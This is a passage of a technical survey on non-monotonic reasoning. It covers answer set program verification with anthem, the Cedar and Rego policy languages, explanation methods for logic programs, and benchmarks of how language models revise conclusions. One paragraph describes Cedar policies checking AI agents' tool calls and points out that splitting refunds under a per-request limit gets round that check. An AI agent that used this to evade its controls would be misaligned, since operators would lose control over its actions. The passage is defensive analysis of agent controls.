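Their main example is the exact cover problem. Given a list of sets, the task is to choose some of them so that every element belongs to exactly one chosen set. For the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {c}, the only solution is to choose {a, b} and {c}. The program has four rules. The first allows any of the sets to be chosen, the second rejects a choice in which two sets overlap, the third counts an element as covered if a chosen set contains it, and the fourth rejects a choice that leaves an element uncovered.

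The specification consists of ordinary first-order formulas. Some are assumptions about the input, such as that the number of sets isn't negative. The others describe an exact cover. Anthem proceeds as follows:

1. It checks that the program is tight, meaning that its dependency graph has no cycle made up only of positive arrows. It also checks that auxiliary relations, such as "covered", don't depend on themselves through one another.
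2. It translates the rules into first-order formulas, with a separate kind of variable for whole numbers because the rules can contain arithmetic.
3. It forms Clark's completion, which replaces "if" with "if and only if". For example, an element is covered if and only if some chosen set contains it.
4. It splits the task in two. The forward direction is to derive the specification from the completion, which shows that every answer the program gives is an exact cover. The backward direction is to derive the completion's other formulas from the specification and the definition of "covered", which shows that the program misses no exact cover.
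5. It passes each formula to Vampire, with a time limit. Once Vampire has proved a formula, anthem adds it to the premises for the next proof.

The last step relies on monotonicity, since a proved formula can only help prove later ones. The whole proof for the exact cover program took 0.37 seconds on an Intel Core i7 processor. The proof holds for any number of sets, whereas running the program checks only one list at a time.

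Anthem needs the tightness condition because Vampire works with the completion, which allows atoms to support each other in a circle, as Ann's and Bob's flags did. This can't happen in a tight program, so every model of the completion is stable. A tight program can still have cycles through "not", and it can have several stable models or none. But the condition excludes many useful programs. For example, to find everyone who belongs to a department through any number of sub-departments, a programmer would normally use a relation that depends positively on itself.

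Vampire also needed much more help with a program of only two rules that finds the largest whole number whose square is at most n. Fandinno and colleagues had to supply 13 lemmas for it to prove along the way. Even then, it couldn't complete the forward direction until they added an instance of mathematical induction as an axiom, which anthem accepted without proof. The axiom is true, but a mistake in such an axiom could make the premises inconsistent and the verification worthless.

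Heuer extended anthem to check strong equivalence for programs with "not". His method gives each relation a "here" version and a "there" version, and adds axioms stating that whatever is true here is true there. A classical prover such as Vampire can then do the reasoning. In 2023, *On Heuer’s Procedure for Verifying Strong Equivalence*, by Fandinno and Lifschitz, reported that the theorem meant to justify this method was false. For example, the facts p(2 + 3) and p(5) are strongly equivalent, but Heuer's theorem also covered interpretations in which "2 + 3" and "5" stand for different things. Lifschitz had made the same mistake in an earlier paper with two colleagues. Fandinno and Lifschitz proved that the procedure is still correct, using a theorem restricted to the standard meaning of arithmetic.

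### What version 2.0 can and can't prove

*ANTHEM 2.0* (Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines the earlier ones. It checks specifications, strong equivalence, and a weaker relation called external equivalence. Two programs are externally equivalent if they give the same output for every input that a "user guide" permits, so this relation can accept changes that strong equivalence would reject. For example, one program in the paper finds the prime numbers between a and b by listing products of whole numbers from 2 to b and removing them. A faster version lists fewer products. The two programs have different stable models, because the models include the lists of products, but they find the same primes.

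Version 2.0 also lets users write a proof outline with definitions, lemmas and inductive lemmas. For an inductive lemma, Vampire has to prove the first case and the step from each number to the next, so the user no longer has to add induction as an unproved axiom. The table shows some of the results with eight processor cores and a limit of five minutes:

| Task | Time without an outline | Time with an outline |
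|---|---|---|
| Primes: all products or fewer products | 0.54 s | not needed |
| Primes: fewer products or a square-root limit | no proof | 29.47 s |
| Integer division | no proof | 1.68 s |
| Two solutions to the frame problem | no proof | 7.88 s |

The programs in the last row use different rules to express that things stay where they are unless something moves them. Anthem proved them externally equivalent for any number of time steps, using an outline with just one lemma, that anything with a location is a person. These programs aren't tight, because a person's location at one time depends on their location at the time before. They are "locally tight", a weaker condition that allows this, but nobody has an effective procedure for checking it. The user has to prove local tightness by hand and then switch off anthem's tightness check, so a mistake in that proof could invalidate the result.

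Programs don't have to be tight to be checked for strong equivalence. Anthem took 0.05 seconds to show that two ways of generating a transitive relation are strongly equivalent. One chooses some pairs and uses a rule to add any that are missing, while the other uses a constraint to reject choices with missing pairs. On another strong-equivalence task, the older tool took 69.45 seconds and version 2.0 took 1.20.

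Anthem 2.0 still doesn't accept aggregates, which are expressions for counting or adding things up. It also won't check the external behaviour of programs that aren't tight unless the user manually overrides this restriction. If Vampire finds no proof, the programs may still be equivalent, since it may only need more time or another lemma. The example problems that Fandinno and colleagues tested are all small, so their timings don't indicate how the tool would perform on a program with thousands of rules.

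### Policies in a restricted language

An alternative to proving theorems about each program is to restrict the language so that every program has the required properties. Designers have done this for authorisation policies, which determine who may do what in a computer system. In Cedar, a language that Amazon released in 2023, each policy either permits or forbids certain requests. The decision procedure is the same for every set of policies:

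allow if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy applies.

Cedar, a language for writing access policies, approves a request if at least one "permit" policy applies and no "forbid" policy does. Otherwise, it denies the request. This is non-monotonic, because adding a "forbid" policy can turn an approval into a denial. But a policy can't refer to another policy's result, so the policies can't form cycles, and each request has exactly one answer. Cedar negates policy results only when it checks that no "forbid" policy applies, so adding a "forbid" policy can never cause an approval, nor can adding a "permit" policy cause a denial.

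This answers part of the critic's objection that even a monotonic system can't guarantee that the door stays shut. If the security team writes a policy that forbids entry to suspended people, no policy from another department can override it. But this guarantee doesn't cover changes to the facts. If a clerk deletes the record of Ann's suspension, the "forbid" policy no longer applies to her.

Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean and proved that any applicable "forbid" policy overrides every "permit" policy, that no request succeeds without an applicable "permit" policy, and that the order of the policies makes no difference. Customers run a separate program written in Rust, which these proofs don't cover. The developers compare the program with the model on many randomly generated inputs, which can reveal differences but can't prove that there are none. They also kept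 loops out of the language, which lets an automatic solver compare two versions of a policy set for all possible requests.

Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, gives authors more freedom. They can define their own relations and decide how to combine them, so the effect of a new rule depends on how the other rules use its result. Rego rejects recursive rules, which avoids the problem of multiple stable models. Its "not" is a form of negation as failure and succeeds when an expression is either false or undefined. An expression is undefined if it refers to a field that doesn't exist. A rule that admits employees who are "not suspended" will therefore let someone in if the "suspended" field is missing or the author has misspelt its name.

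Cedar treats a missing field as an error and skips the policy that contains it. The result depends on how the author phrased the exception:

| Policy | Decision for an employee with no "suspended" field |
|---|---|
| Rego: allow employees who are not suspended | allow |
| Cedar: permit employees unless they are suspended | deny |
| Cedar: permit employees; forbid suspended people | allow |

In the second row, Cedar skips the only policy that could permit entry. In the third, it skips the policy that would have forbidden entry. So the "forbid" policy protects the security team against other departments but not against incomplete data. Cedar has a validator to catch this mistake. If the author declares the field optional, the validator rejects policies that use it without first checking that it exists. But the author has to supply the declaration and run the validator, and the data has to match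 the declaration.

Companies have begun to apply such policies to AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which software tools to use. In December 2025, Amazon announced a preview of a service that checks an agent's tool calls against Cedar policies before they reach the tool. A company can, for instance, permit only refunds below $500. The service blocks a forbidden call whatever reasoning led to it, so the check doesn't depend on predicting what the model will conclude. However, it covers only calls that pass through the service, and Cedar decides each request separately. The $500 limit therefore doesn't stop an agent from making ten refunds of $499, unless the request includes a running total and a policy tests it.

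## Can such a system explain its conclusions?

If a Cedar policy forbids a refund, an engineer can explain the refusal by pointing to that policy. To explain an approval, the engineer has to point to a "permit" policy and also show that no "forbid" policy applied. Explaining any conclusion that depends on a "not" requires this kind of proof of absence, which can be much longer than pointing to the rule that applied.

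A classical proof has only the first part. With the original door rules and the single fact "employee", the explanation of Ann's permit has both:

- **Present:** the fact "employee" and the rule "permit if employee and not suspended".
- **Absent:** "suspended", because its only rule requires "flagged", and "flagged", because it isn't a fact and no rule has it as its head.

If somebody adds "flagged", "employee" is still a fact and the permit rule hasn't changed, so everything the explanation lists as present is still there. The explanation is wrong only because something it lists as absent is now present. An auditor who had kept only the list of what is present would have true statements supporting a permit that no longer follows.

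### Building a justification step by step

A truth maintenance system records that "permit" needs "suspended" to be OUT. A full explanation also has to show why "suspended" isn't derivable. Pontelli, Son and Elkhatib (2008), in *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics*, defined a graph that does this, which they called an off-line justification. It explains an atom's truth value in a stable model that a solver has already found. Atoms that are true in the model have a plus sign, and false ones have a minus sign. For Ann's permit, the construction goes like this:

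1. Start with permit⁺ and find a rule for "permit" whose conditions all hold. The only rule requires "employee" and "not suspended", so draw arrows to employee⁺ and suspended⁻.
2. "Employee" is a fact, so draw an arrow from it to ⊤, the symbol for facts.
3. "Suspended" is false, so every rule for it must fail. Pick enough failing conditions to block all of these rules, and no more than necessary. There is only one rule, and its condition "flagged" fails, so draw an arrow to flagged⁻.
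4. No fact or rule supplies "flagged", so draw an arrow from it to ⊥, the symbol for atoms without rules.

One rule that derives a true atom is enough to explain it, but to explain a false atom, step 3 has to block every rule that could have derived it.

A conclusion can also have several justifications. If Ann has a review but no flag, the rule for "suspended" fails both because she has no flag and because she is cleared. Either reason is enough, so her permit has two justifications.

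The method doesn't allow a true atom to support itself through a chain of positive arrows, but it does allow an atom to be false for circular reasons. With the shared-badge rules, for example, Ann has no flag because Bob has none, and Bob has none because Ann has none. This justification is legitimate because nothing outside the circle supports either flag.

The extra rule "cleared if not suspended" makes explanation harder. Suppose Ann is an employee with a flag and no review. In the stable model where she has a permit, she isn't suspended because she is cleared, and she is cleared because she isn't suspended. Pontelli and colleagues end such a circular explanation with a third symbol, "assume". It applies only to atoms that are false in the stable model, occur under "not", and are left undefined by the well-founded semantics. The justification is then that Ann is an employee and we assume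 that she isn't suspended. In the other stable model, the same method explains her suspension by saying that she has a flag and we assume that she isn't cleared. Both justifications are correct, but neither gives a reason to prefer its model.

Adding a rule can change the explanation of a conclusion even in a model where the conclusion survives. An example from Fandinno and Schulz (2018), in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, becomes, in terms of the door:

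- cleared if not revoked
- suspended if not cleared
- permit if not suspended

"Permit" has one justification, which ends with the absence of any rule for "revoked". If someone adds "revoked if not cleared", there is still a stable model with a permit, but "permit" now has two justifications in that model. One assumes that the clearance wasn't revoked. The other just assumes that there is no suspension, which is shorter but explains less. Only the first remains if we allow no unnecessary assumptions. *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* (Alviano 2023) describes a system that, for this reason, tries to make the set of assumptions as small as possible.

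### Proving each absence

s(CASP) is an interpreter that works backwards from a query, as Prolog does, but computes stable models. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, use it to produce explanations in English. It can explain absences because its compiler adds "dual" rules, which it obtains from Clark's completion and which specify how each atom can fail. For "suspended" and "cleared", they are:

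- not suspended if not flagged
- not suspended if flagged and cleared
- not cleared if not reviewed

The interpreter can now prove "not suspended" in the same way as it proves "permit". It prints the resulting tree using fixed phrases, so for an employee without a flag the explanation would read roughly:

> permit holds, because employee holds, and there is no evidence that suspended holds, because there is no evidence that flagged holds.

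The interpreter also checks the program's constraints with every query and can include them in the explanation. This matters for rules like "logged if permit and not logged", which the compiler turns into constraints. Such a rule can eliminate a model even though "permit" doesn't depend on it.

Arias and colleagues tested s(CASP) on a program that recommends treatments for chronic heart failure and encodes nearly 80 pages of rules. Its explanation for recommending ACE inhibitors, a type of heart drug, cites the stage of the patient's disease and a measurement of heart function. It also reports no evidence of pregnancy or a history of angioedema, a kind of swelling. A doctor can check whether both are really absent, which is important because "no evidence of pregnancy" may only mean that nobody recorded one.

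The program has 1,024 stable models for this query, because it can select or omit treatments that have nothing to do with ACE inhibitors. s(CASP), which computes only the relevant part of a model, took 0.35 seconds. Another tool, xclingo, went through all the models and took 1 minute 53 seconds. Producing the explanation slowed s(CASP) by at most 15%. These timings are for a single query that suited s(CASP)'s method.

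### Leaving the absences out

With xclingo, a programmer attaches text labels to rules or atoms. Cabalar, Fandinno and Muñiz (2020), in *A System for Explainable Answer Set Programming*, describe how it adds an auxiliary atom to each rule to record whether the rule fired, runs the solver clingo, and assembles the labels of the rules that fired into a tree. It skips rules without labels, so the programmer controls the level of detail. It also skips every condition under "not". The difference shows when Ann's permit depends on a review:

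| Facts | Explanation with absences | Explanation in the style of xclingo |
|---|---|---|
| employee | employee; not suspended, because there is no flag | employee |
| employee, flagged, reviewed | employee; not suspended, because a review cleared her | employee |

In the second row, deleting "reviewed" would remove the permit, but the xclingo explanation doesn't mention the review.

Cabalar and colleagues left out absences to keep explanations manageable. In their main example, a light stays off because nothing turns it on. To explain why it is still off after 20 steps, a tool that included absences would have to list every combination of actions that could have turned it on. Fandinno and Schulz make a similar point with a story in which Suzy shoots Billy. Five rules lead from the trigger to his death, and each has possible exceptions, such as wet gunpowder or a bulletproof vest. A list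 of all the exceptions that didn't occur could be longer than the rest of the explanation, and people wouldn't normally say that Billy died because the gunpowder was dry. This argument is good when someone wants to know what caused a past event, but weaker for an engineer who maintains the door rules and needs to know which new facts could change the result.

Leaving out absences doesn't always keep explanations manageable. If a conclusion rests on a chain of n atoms and each atom has two labels, xclingo produces 2ⁿ explanations, so a chain of 30 atoms has more than a billion. In tests on a block-moving problem, the running time grew exponentially with the number of labels per atom.

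### "Why not?"

Suppose Ann has a flag and no review, and the door stays shut. An off-line justification can explain this starting from permit⁻. The permit rule fails because she is suspended. She is suspended because she has a flag and isn't cleared, and she isn't cleared because there is no review. Pontelli and colleagues show that finding the reasons for one atom's truth value takes polynomial time once the solver has found a stable model. For a false atom, a computer finds a failing condition in each of its rules.

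It is harder to explain why "permit" is in *no* stable model. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026), a survey of 15 explanation methods, lists this as a separate question. One way to answer it is to add a constraint requiring "permit" and then explain why the resulting program has no stable model. This means ruling out every candidate. Deciding whether a program has no stable model is co-NP-complete for programs without variables or "or" in the head.

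Some tools return a set of rules that can't all hold together, chosen so that removing any one of them would resolve the conflict. Eiter and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to present such a set to a non-expert. For example, a program for colouring a map with three colours may have no solution because four regions all border one another. Naming the four regions would explain this well, but nobody knows how to derive such explanations in general.

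### "What would have to change?"

Ann is likely to ask next how she can get in. Getting a review, as the answer to "why not?" suggests, may not be enough. Suppose there is another rule, "suspended if badge expired", and her badge has also expired. One working rule is enough to explain why "suspended" is true, so the explanation may mention only the flag. Ann could then get a review and still be unable to get in.

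Damásio and colleagues' "why-not provenance", from 2013, describes changes to the program that would give an atom the desired truth value. Eiter and two colleagues proposed another method in 2023, which looks for an altered program that has a stable model with the desired atoms and without the undesired ones. The altered program must keep as many of the original rules as possible and can add only facts from a list the user supplies.

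The survey illustrates this with a donkey from the Grimms' tale of the Bremen Town Musicians. An old donkey is sold unless it is a musician, a donkey is a musician unless it is sold, and a constraint excludes musicians over 21. The donkey is 25, so it is sold. When a user asks why it isn't a musician, the method identifies the age constraint as the rule to remove. But the donkey is still old enough to be sold, so removing the constraint results in two stable models. The donkey is a musician in only one of them, so the change makes the desired result possible but doesn't guarantee it.

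Finding a change can also take far more computation than explaining a refusal. Suppose Ann may add any of 30 facts to a program without variables. If no rule contains "not", a computer can add all 30 at once. If "permit" still doesn't follow, no selection of them will help. If it does follow, the computer can remove the facts one at a time, putting back any that are necessary. After 31 runs, it has a list of only necessary facts.

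This shortcut fails when rules contain "not". If the available facts are "employee" and "flagged", adding both doesn't produce a permit, but adding "employee" alone does. Deciding whether any selection of facts produces a permit is NP-complete even for stratified programs, although running such a program once takes linear time. Each available fact can stand for a variable in a logic puzzle, true if it is added and false otherwise. Rules can then check each condition of the puzzle and derive "permit" if all of them hold, so finding the right facts means solving the puzzle.

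### Using an explanation to predict

A justification explains one conclusion of one theory, but it also gives some information about larger theories. If it includes the absences and makes no assumptions, its false atoms are the ones to watch when the theory grows. For Ann with the single fact "employee", these are "suspended" and "flagged". Adding facts or rules with other heads leaves the justification intact, so "permit" still follows. An xclingo explanation doesn't list these atoms.

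When a new fact is on the watch list, the justification doesn't show whether the conclusion still holds. If Ann is flagged, the justification that relies on her not being flagged fails, but she keeps her permit if she also has a review. The engineer has to evaluate the program again with the new fact to find out.

Shorter explanations may be easier to read without helping readers predict what a program will conclude. In their survey, Eiter and colleagues report a 2026 finding by Saribatur and others that grouping details together helps people understand explanations, while omitting details reduces mental effort. They don't report any test of whether readers can predict a program's answer after a new fact arrives. They also found no method that explains why a program has so many or so few stable models.

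An explanation can suggest the wrong prediction, as in an eye-treatment program that Arias and colleagues use as an example. For Peter, a short-sighted student, the program recommends an intraocular lens, which a surgeon implants in the eye. According to s(CASP)'s explanation, the program rules out laser surgery because Peter is short of money. It concludes this because he is a student and there is no evidence that his parents are rich. A reader might expect adding "rich parents" to make the program recommend laser surgery. But its rules allow laser surgery only without a corrective lens, and vice versa. With the new fact, the program has two stable models, one with laser surgery and one that still recommends the intraocular lens.

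## How do language models handle conclusions that new information can overturn?

Adding the fact "rich parents" to the eye-treatment program and running it shows which conclusions follow, because the definition of a stable model determines them. No such definition exists for a language model, a program that continues a text by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word. It computes each choice from the text so far and from billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on a large body of writing.

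Suppose someone puts the three door rules into a prompt, adds that Ann is an employee, and asks whether she gets a permit. The model answers "yes". The person then adds that Ann has a flag, and the model changes its answer to "no". This is correct, but the model may not have used the rules. It might have answered "no" after any bad news about Ann, including news that the rules don't cover. A model can also use information that isn't in the prompt. If it concludes that Tweety can't fly because he is a penguin, it may be using a rule in the prompt or what it learned about penguins in training.

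Researchers compare edits that change the meaning of evidence with edits that don't, to tell whether a model is revising its conclusion or reacting to wording. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) does this for a language model that looks for evidence before it answers questions. The model should keep its answer when the evidence is paraphrased, and it did so 92.21% of the time. When an edit changed what the evidence supported, the model responded correctly only 69.36% of the time. In one example, the evidence names a museum's founder and the town where she was born, and the experimenters delete the sentence about her birth. A comparison system still named the town and cited the remaining sentence, which doesn't mention it.

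Three abilities are easy to confuse: working out what a non-monotonic engine would conclude from given rules, revising one's own earlier answer when necessary, and keeping that answer when new text makes no logical difference. A model that does well at one may not do well at the others.

### Matching an engine's conclusions

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 1,440 problems whose answers a symbolic engine computes or checks. The problems use ASPIC+, a formal system in which arguments can defeat one another. An argument starts from premises and applies rules, some of which allow exceptions. It can attack another argument by contradicting one of its premises or its conclusion, or by giving a reason why one of its rules doesn't apply. Stated preferences determine whether some of these attacks succeed. For most of the problems, the engine uses a semantics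 that gives every theory exactly one result, as the well-founded semantics does for logic programs. Each claim comes out as justified, overruled or undecided. A second, separately written engine gave the same answers in all 11,400 comparisons.

Each of the twelve tasks has 120 problems. In six tasks, the model analyses a theory, for example by finding the status of several claims. In the other six, it changes a theory, for example by adding rules so that a justified claim becomes overruled. The engine applies the model's changes and recomputes the result, so any change that works counts if it is at most twice as long as the shortest known solution.

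The "perturbation" task tests non-monotonicity directly. The model receives a theory and an update, and must list every original claim whose status changes, along with its new status. If the theory were the original door rules with the fact "employee", and the update were "flagged", the answer would have to include "suspended" and "permit" but not "cleared". An answer that left out "suspended" would get only partial credit.

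| Model and reasoning effort | Complete successes on "perturbation" | Partial-credit score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 86.7% | 98.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 53.3% | 80.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 64.2% | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 46.7% | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium | 25.0% | 87.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, extra high | 24.2% | 72.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, high | 5.0% | 34.5 |

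Deveci and colleagues examined the failures of 20 combinations of model and reasoning setting, none from the Gemini family. These combinations failed on 2,223 of 2,400 attempts at the perturbation task. In 1,751 of those failures, the answer contained at least one wrong judgement. In another 363, the answer contained no errors but left out some of the changed claims. Across all six analysis tasks, only 6 of 11,671 failures were correct answers in the wrong layout, so formatting doesn't explain the low scores.

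Gemini 3.8 Flash did best over all twelve tasks, with 82.4% complete successes at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview followed with 62.9% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 45.0%, while the smallest model solved nothing. The test didn't include Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so other current models may do better.

Scores fall as the theories become more complex. Between the first five and the last five of the benchmark's 15 levels, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 88.1% to 76.5%, and GPT-OSS 120B from 45.2% to 16.0%. Partial-credit scores fall much less. When Qwen3.5 27B had to determine the status of several claims, its rate of complete success fell from 72.5% to 10.0%, but its partial-credit score fell only from 95.1 to 84.5.

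The test fails an answer for a single mistake, so even rare mistakes can make complete successes uncommon when a problem has many claims. Complete successes would be even rarer than they are if mistakes were independent, so mistakes must cluster in particular problems. Accuracy was lower for longer derivations in 19 of the 20 combinations, and models made more mistakes on undecided claims than on other claims in 16. The number of claims in the question made no such difference.

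A model's score also depends on details of the task that are hard to rank by difficulty. The engine can compare conflicting arguments by the last rules with exceptions that each one applies ("last-link"), or it can also take premises and earlier rules into account ("weakest-link"). Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.9% under last-link and 71.8% under weakest-link. But when diagnosing why a claim fails, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28.3% under last-link and 73.3% under weakest-link. The last-link and weakest-link problems use different theories, which may account for some of these differences.

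More reasoning usually helps, but it can also lower a model's score. Raising Qwen3.8 27B's reasoning effort from low to extra high increased its overall score from 28.4% to 39.2%. On a task in which the model has to overturn a claim and may add rules that have no exceptions, the same change cut its score from 50.8% to 11.7%.

### Training on the engine's verdicts

An engine that can check answers can also supply rewards for training. Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5 4B, on freshly generated problems, rewarding it when the engine accepted a complete answer and giving partial credit on some tasks. On 1,440 new problems, the share it solved completely rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. At complexity levels above any in its training, that share rose from 6.2% to 38.4%.

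Most of the improvement came from tasks that require changing a theory, where the score rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On the analysis tasks, it rose from 16.4% to 26.6%. So the trained model became good at finding changes that produce a desired result, but it still usually failed to work out the complete result of a given theory. The experiment was a single training run on one model.

Deveci and colleagues also gave the model earlier tests of revisable reasoning, including δ-NLI (Rudinger et al., 2020), LogicNMR (Xiu et al., 2022), BoardgameQA (Kazemi et al., 2023), Belief-R (Wilie et al., 2024), and DEFREASING (Allaway and McKeown, 2025).

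| Test | What the model has to do | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicNMR | apply explicit default rules as facts arrive | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| BoardgameQA | settle conflicts using stated preferences | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| δ-NLI | judge whether new evidence strengthens or weakens a conclusion | 82.4% | 84.4% |
| DEFREASING | decide which properties a kind of thing inherits | 70.0% | 70.2% |
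| Belief-R | keep or revise an earlier conclusion | 49.9% | 49.6% |
| ArgGYM, new problems | all twelve tasks | 20.4% | 53.3% |

A small model scores 94% on one test of non-monotonic reasoning and 20% on another. In the Belief-R test, a model draws a conclusion, receives a new premise and then answers again. The score is the average of its accuracy on cases that call for a revision and its accuracy on cases that don't, so a model that never revises can get about 50%. Deveci and colleagues report that the small model almost never revised a conclusion when it should have on this test, either before or after training.

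### Keeping a conclusion that no longer follows

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) studies this kind of failure in longer conversations. Its software generates rules about invented things, such as "Kitylu" and "Atool", so a model can't answer from what it learned about real birds. Each conversation starts with rules and a question, such as whether a certain Kitylu has a certain property. Facts then arrive one at a time, and after each one the model answers the question again with "yes", "no" or "unknown". A fixed procedure computes the correct answer from everything stated so far.

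The experiment used 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. A third of the conversations are about chains of default rules. In the rest, categories inherit properties from broader categories unless something blocks the inheritance.

Sadhu and colleagues looked at the updates that arrived when a model's previous answer was "yes". They subtracted its accuracy after defeating updates from its accuracy after supporting ones, and called a positive difference confirmation bias. The table gives this difference in percentage points for some of the ten models and settings:

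| Model | Default rules | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 48 |

When reasoning with default rules, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after about 97% of supporting updates but only 3.5% of defeating ones. This gap is hard to see in its overall accuracy, which was 64.3% in the easier conversations about default rules because many updates don't require a change from "yes".

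The results described as "confirmation bias" could mean that a model favours evidence for what it has already concluded, as the name suggests, or, more simply, that it repeats its previous answer without working it out again. A program that always answered "yes" would have a difference of 100 points without weighing any evidence. Only exact answers count as correct, so a model that moved from "yes" to "unknown" when the right answer was "no" would also be marked wrong. This scoring may have affected GPT-5-mini's results. The model was wrong after about 80% of defeating updates about default rules, yet it kept its initial answer in only 2% of the cases where the correct answer changed during the conversation.

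In the conversations about default rules, the models also had to state whether each update strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of defeating updates as weakening, but answered the main question correctly after only 20.3% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that these models can recognise the effect of an update and still fail to act on it.

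This recognition often failed when they reversed the order of the two questions. When Gemma-4-31B had to label the update before answering the main question, the share of defeating updates it labelled as weakening fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. For Qwen3-32B without thinking, the share fell from 80.3% to 41.4%, and the bias on the main question grew from 67 points to 82. A correct label in the original order is therefore poor evidence that the model reliably understands the update and merely fails to apply it.

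Turning on "thinking", in which the model generates a long stretch of reasoning before its answer, nearly removed Qwen3-32B's bias with default rules. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that a failure to revise isn't a fixed property of a model. But Sadhu and colleagues tested only one other configuration with such reasoning, GPT-5-mini, and it still had a difference of 67 points.

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) makes one small edit to the premises of a logic problem, then measures separately how often a model keeps an answer that should change and how often it changes one that should stay. Qwen3-1.7B was right every time the edit added support for a conclusion and wrong every time the edit removed support or added a fact that overturned the conclusion. It never changed a correct answer after an irrelevant addition. Neither did Qwen3-0.6B, but only because it answered "uncertain"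 to everything after the edit.

The results cover four small models with 20 or 30 problems each, so one answer can shift a score by several points. The direction of the result still agrees with what Sadhu and colleagues found in larger models. A model can simply match a new supporting fact with its conclusion, but when support is removed, it has to work out that nothing else supports the conclusion.

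### "Birds fly" and "all birds fly"

People usually state rules with exceptions as generics, sentences such as "birds fly" that contain neither "all" nor "most". In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models from 2024 and earlier on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. One pattern infers that Tweety flies from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird". Others include the Nixon example and cases where information about penguins overrides information about birds. They took the correct answers from expert judgements in the literature on non-monotonic logic, and they note that people often resist some of these inferences.

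Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were right about 96% of the time on the patterns that experts agree on. Five more models scored between 91% and 94%. Replacing real kinds of things with invented ones such as "zarpies" hardly changed the pattern of answers, which suggests that the models weren't just recalling facts about birds.

But a high score doesn't mean that a model treats "birds fly" as a rule with exceptions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked whether "Tweety flies" follows *deductively* from the same kind of premises. It doesn't, because Tweety could be an exception. It would follow from "all birds fly". These are the average scores of the 28 models on this pattern:

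| Premise and question | Correct answer | Models' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Birds fly": can we reasonably infer that Tweety flies? | yes | 80.5% |
| "Birds fly": does it follow deductively? | no | 25.1% |
| "All birds fly": does it follow deductively? | yes | 74.8% |

Models that did better on the question about reasonable inference tended to do worse on the question about deduction from a generic. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that models either fail to distinguish the two kinds of inference or read generics as universal statements. Some models may tend to answer "yes", but that can't be the whole explanation, because the models averaged 87% on a pattern whose correct answer is "no". That pattern doesn't require a search for an exception, though, because its premises state that Tweety doesn't fly.

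Asking models to write out their reasoning before answering often lowered their accuracy. Among models that had scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by 11 points on average. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken read three models' wrong answers, they found reasoning that treated an exception as a refutation of the rule, or required deductive proof when the question didn't. Two versions of GPT-4o improved by 5 and 17 points.

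This seems to conflict with the benefit of thinking for Qwen3-32B. One difference is that developers trained Qwen3-32B to generate such reasoning, whereas the older models were only instructed to. The tasks also differ. A longer chain of default rules takes several steps to work through, but the inference about Tweety takes only one, and extra reasoning gives the model more chances to treat it as a question about deduction.

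### Facts that shouldn't matter

Early tests of how irrelevant information affects language models used school arithmetic. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to each problem in a test called GSM-IC, and models often got the answer wrong as a result. GSM-NoOp, from 2024, used clauses that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. One problem about picking kiwis mentions that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

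When reasoning with default rules, the best models that Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested usually ignored irrelevant facts, but there were odd exceptions. Suppose heavy blocks are normally on the table, blocks A and B are heavy, and A is an exception to this rule. It is reasonable to conclude that B is on the table. On problems of this form, one version of GPT-4o did no better than guessing and Gemini 1.5 Pro did considerably worse, although the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got 75% right.

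Sadhu and colleagues report newer results from conversations about branching categories, in which some updates concern a branch that has no bearing on the question. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of these updates, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so after fewer than 1%. GPT-5.1 also answered 96.6% of the questions correctly in the easier conversations of this kind, so its stability here isn't just a result of never changing its answers.

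Negative wording can mislead a model even when it has no logical effect. In conversations about default rules, some updates sounded negative but changed nothing because the conclusion had already been defeated. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 83.9% of these updates as weakening the conclusion.

The order of the premises shouldn't matter either. It doesn't change a program's stable models, although it can stop a Prolog search from finishing. Kirkpatrick and Sterken reversed the premises of some short inferences and found that models usually did better with the more specific premise first. On one pattern, this raised Code Llama 13B's score from 0% to about 80%, but GPT-4 Turbo got worse with the same change. On the Tweety pattern, the better order often switched when the prompt included worked examples, so the results don't give a reliable rule for which premise to put first.

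Wording had similar effects. When Kirkpatrick and Sterken rephrased the question about the blocks, the models' answers to some versions had a correlation of 0.99, but for another version the correlation was close to zero. These models are all at least two years old, and newer ones may be less sensitive. But several more recent models changed their labels when Sadhu and colleagues swapped two questions, so order still matters.

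### From a test score to a deployed model

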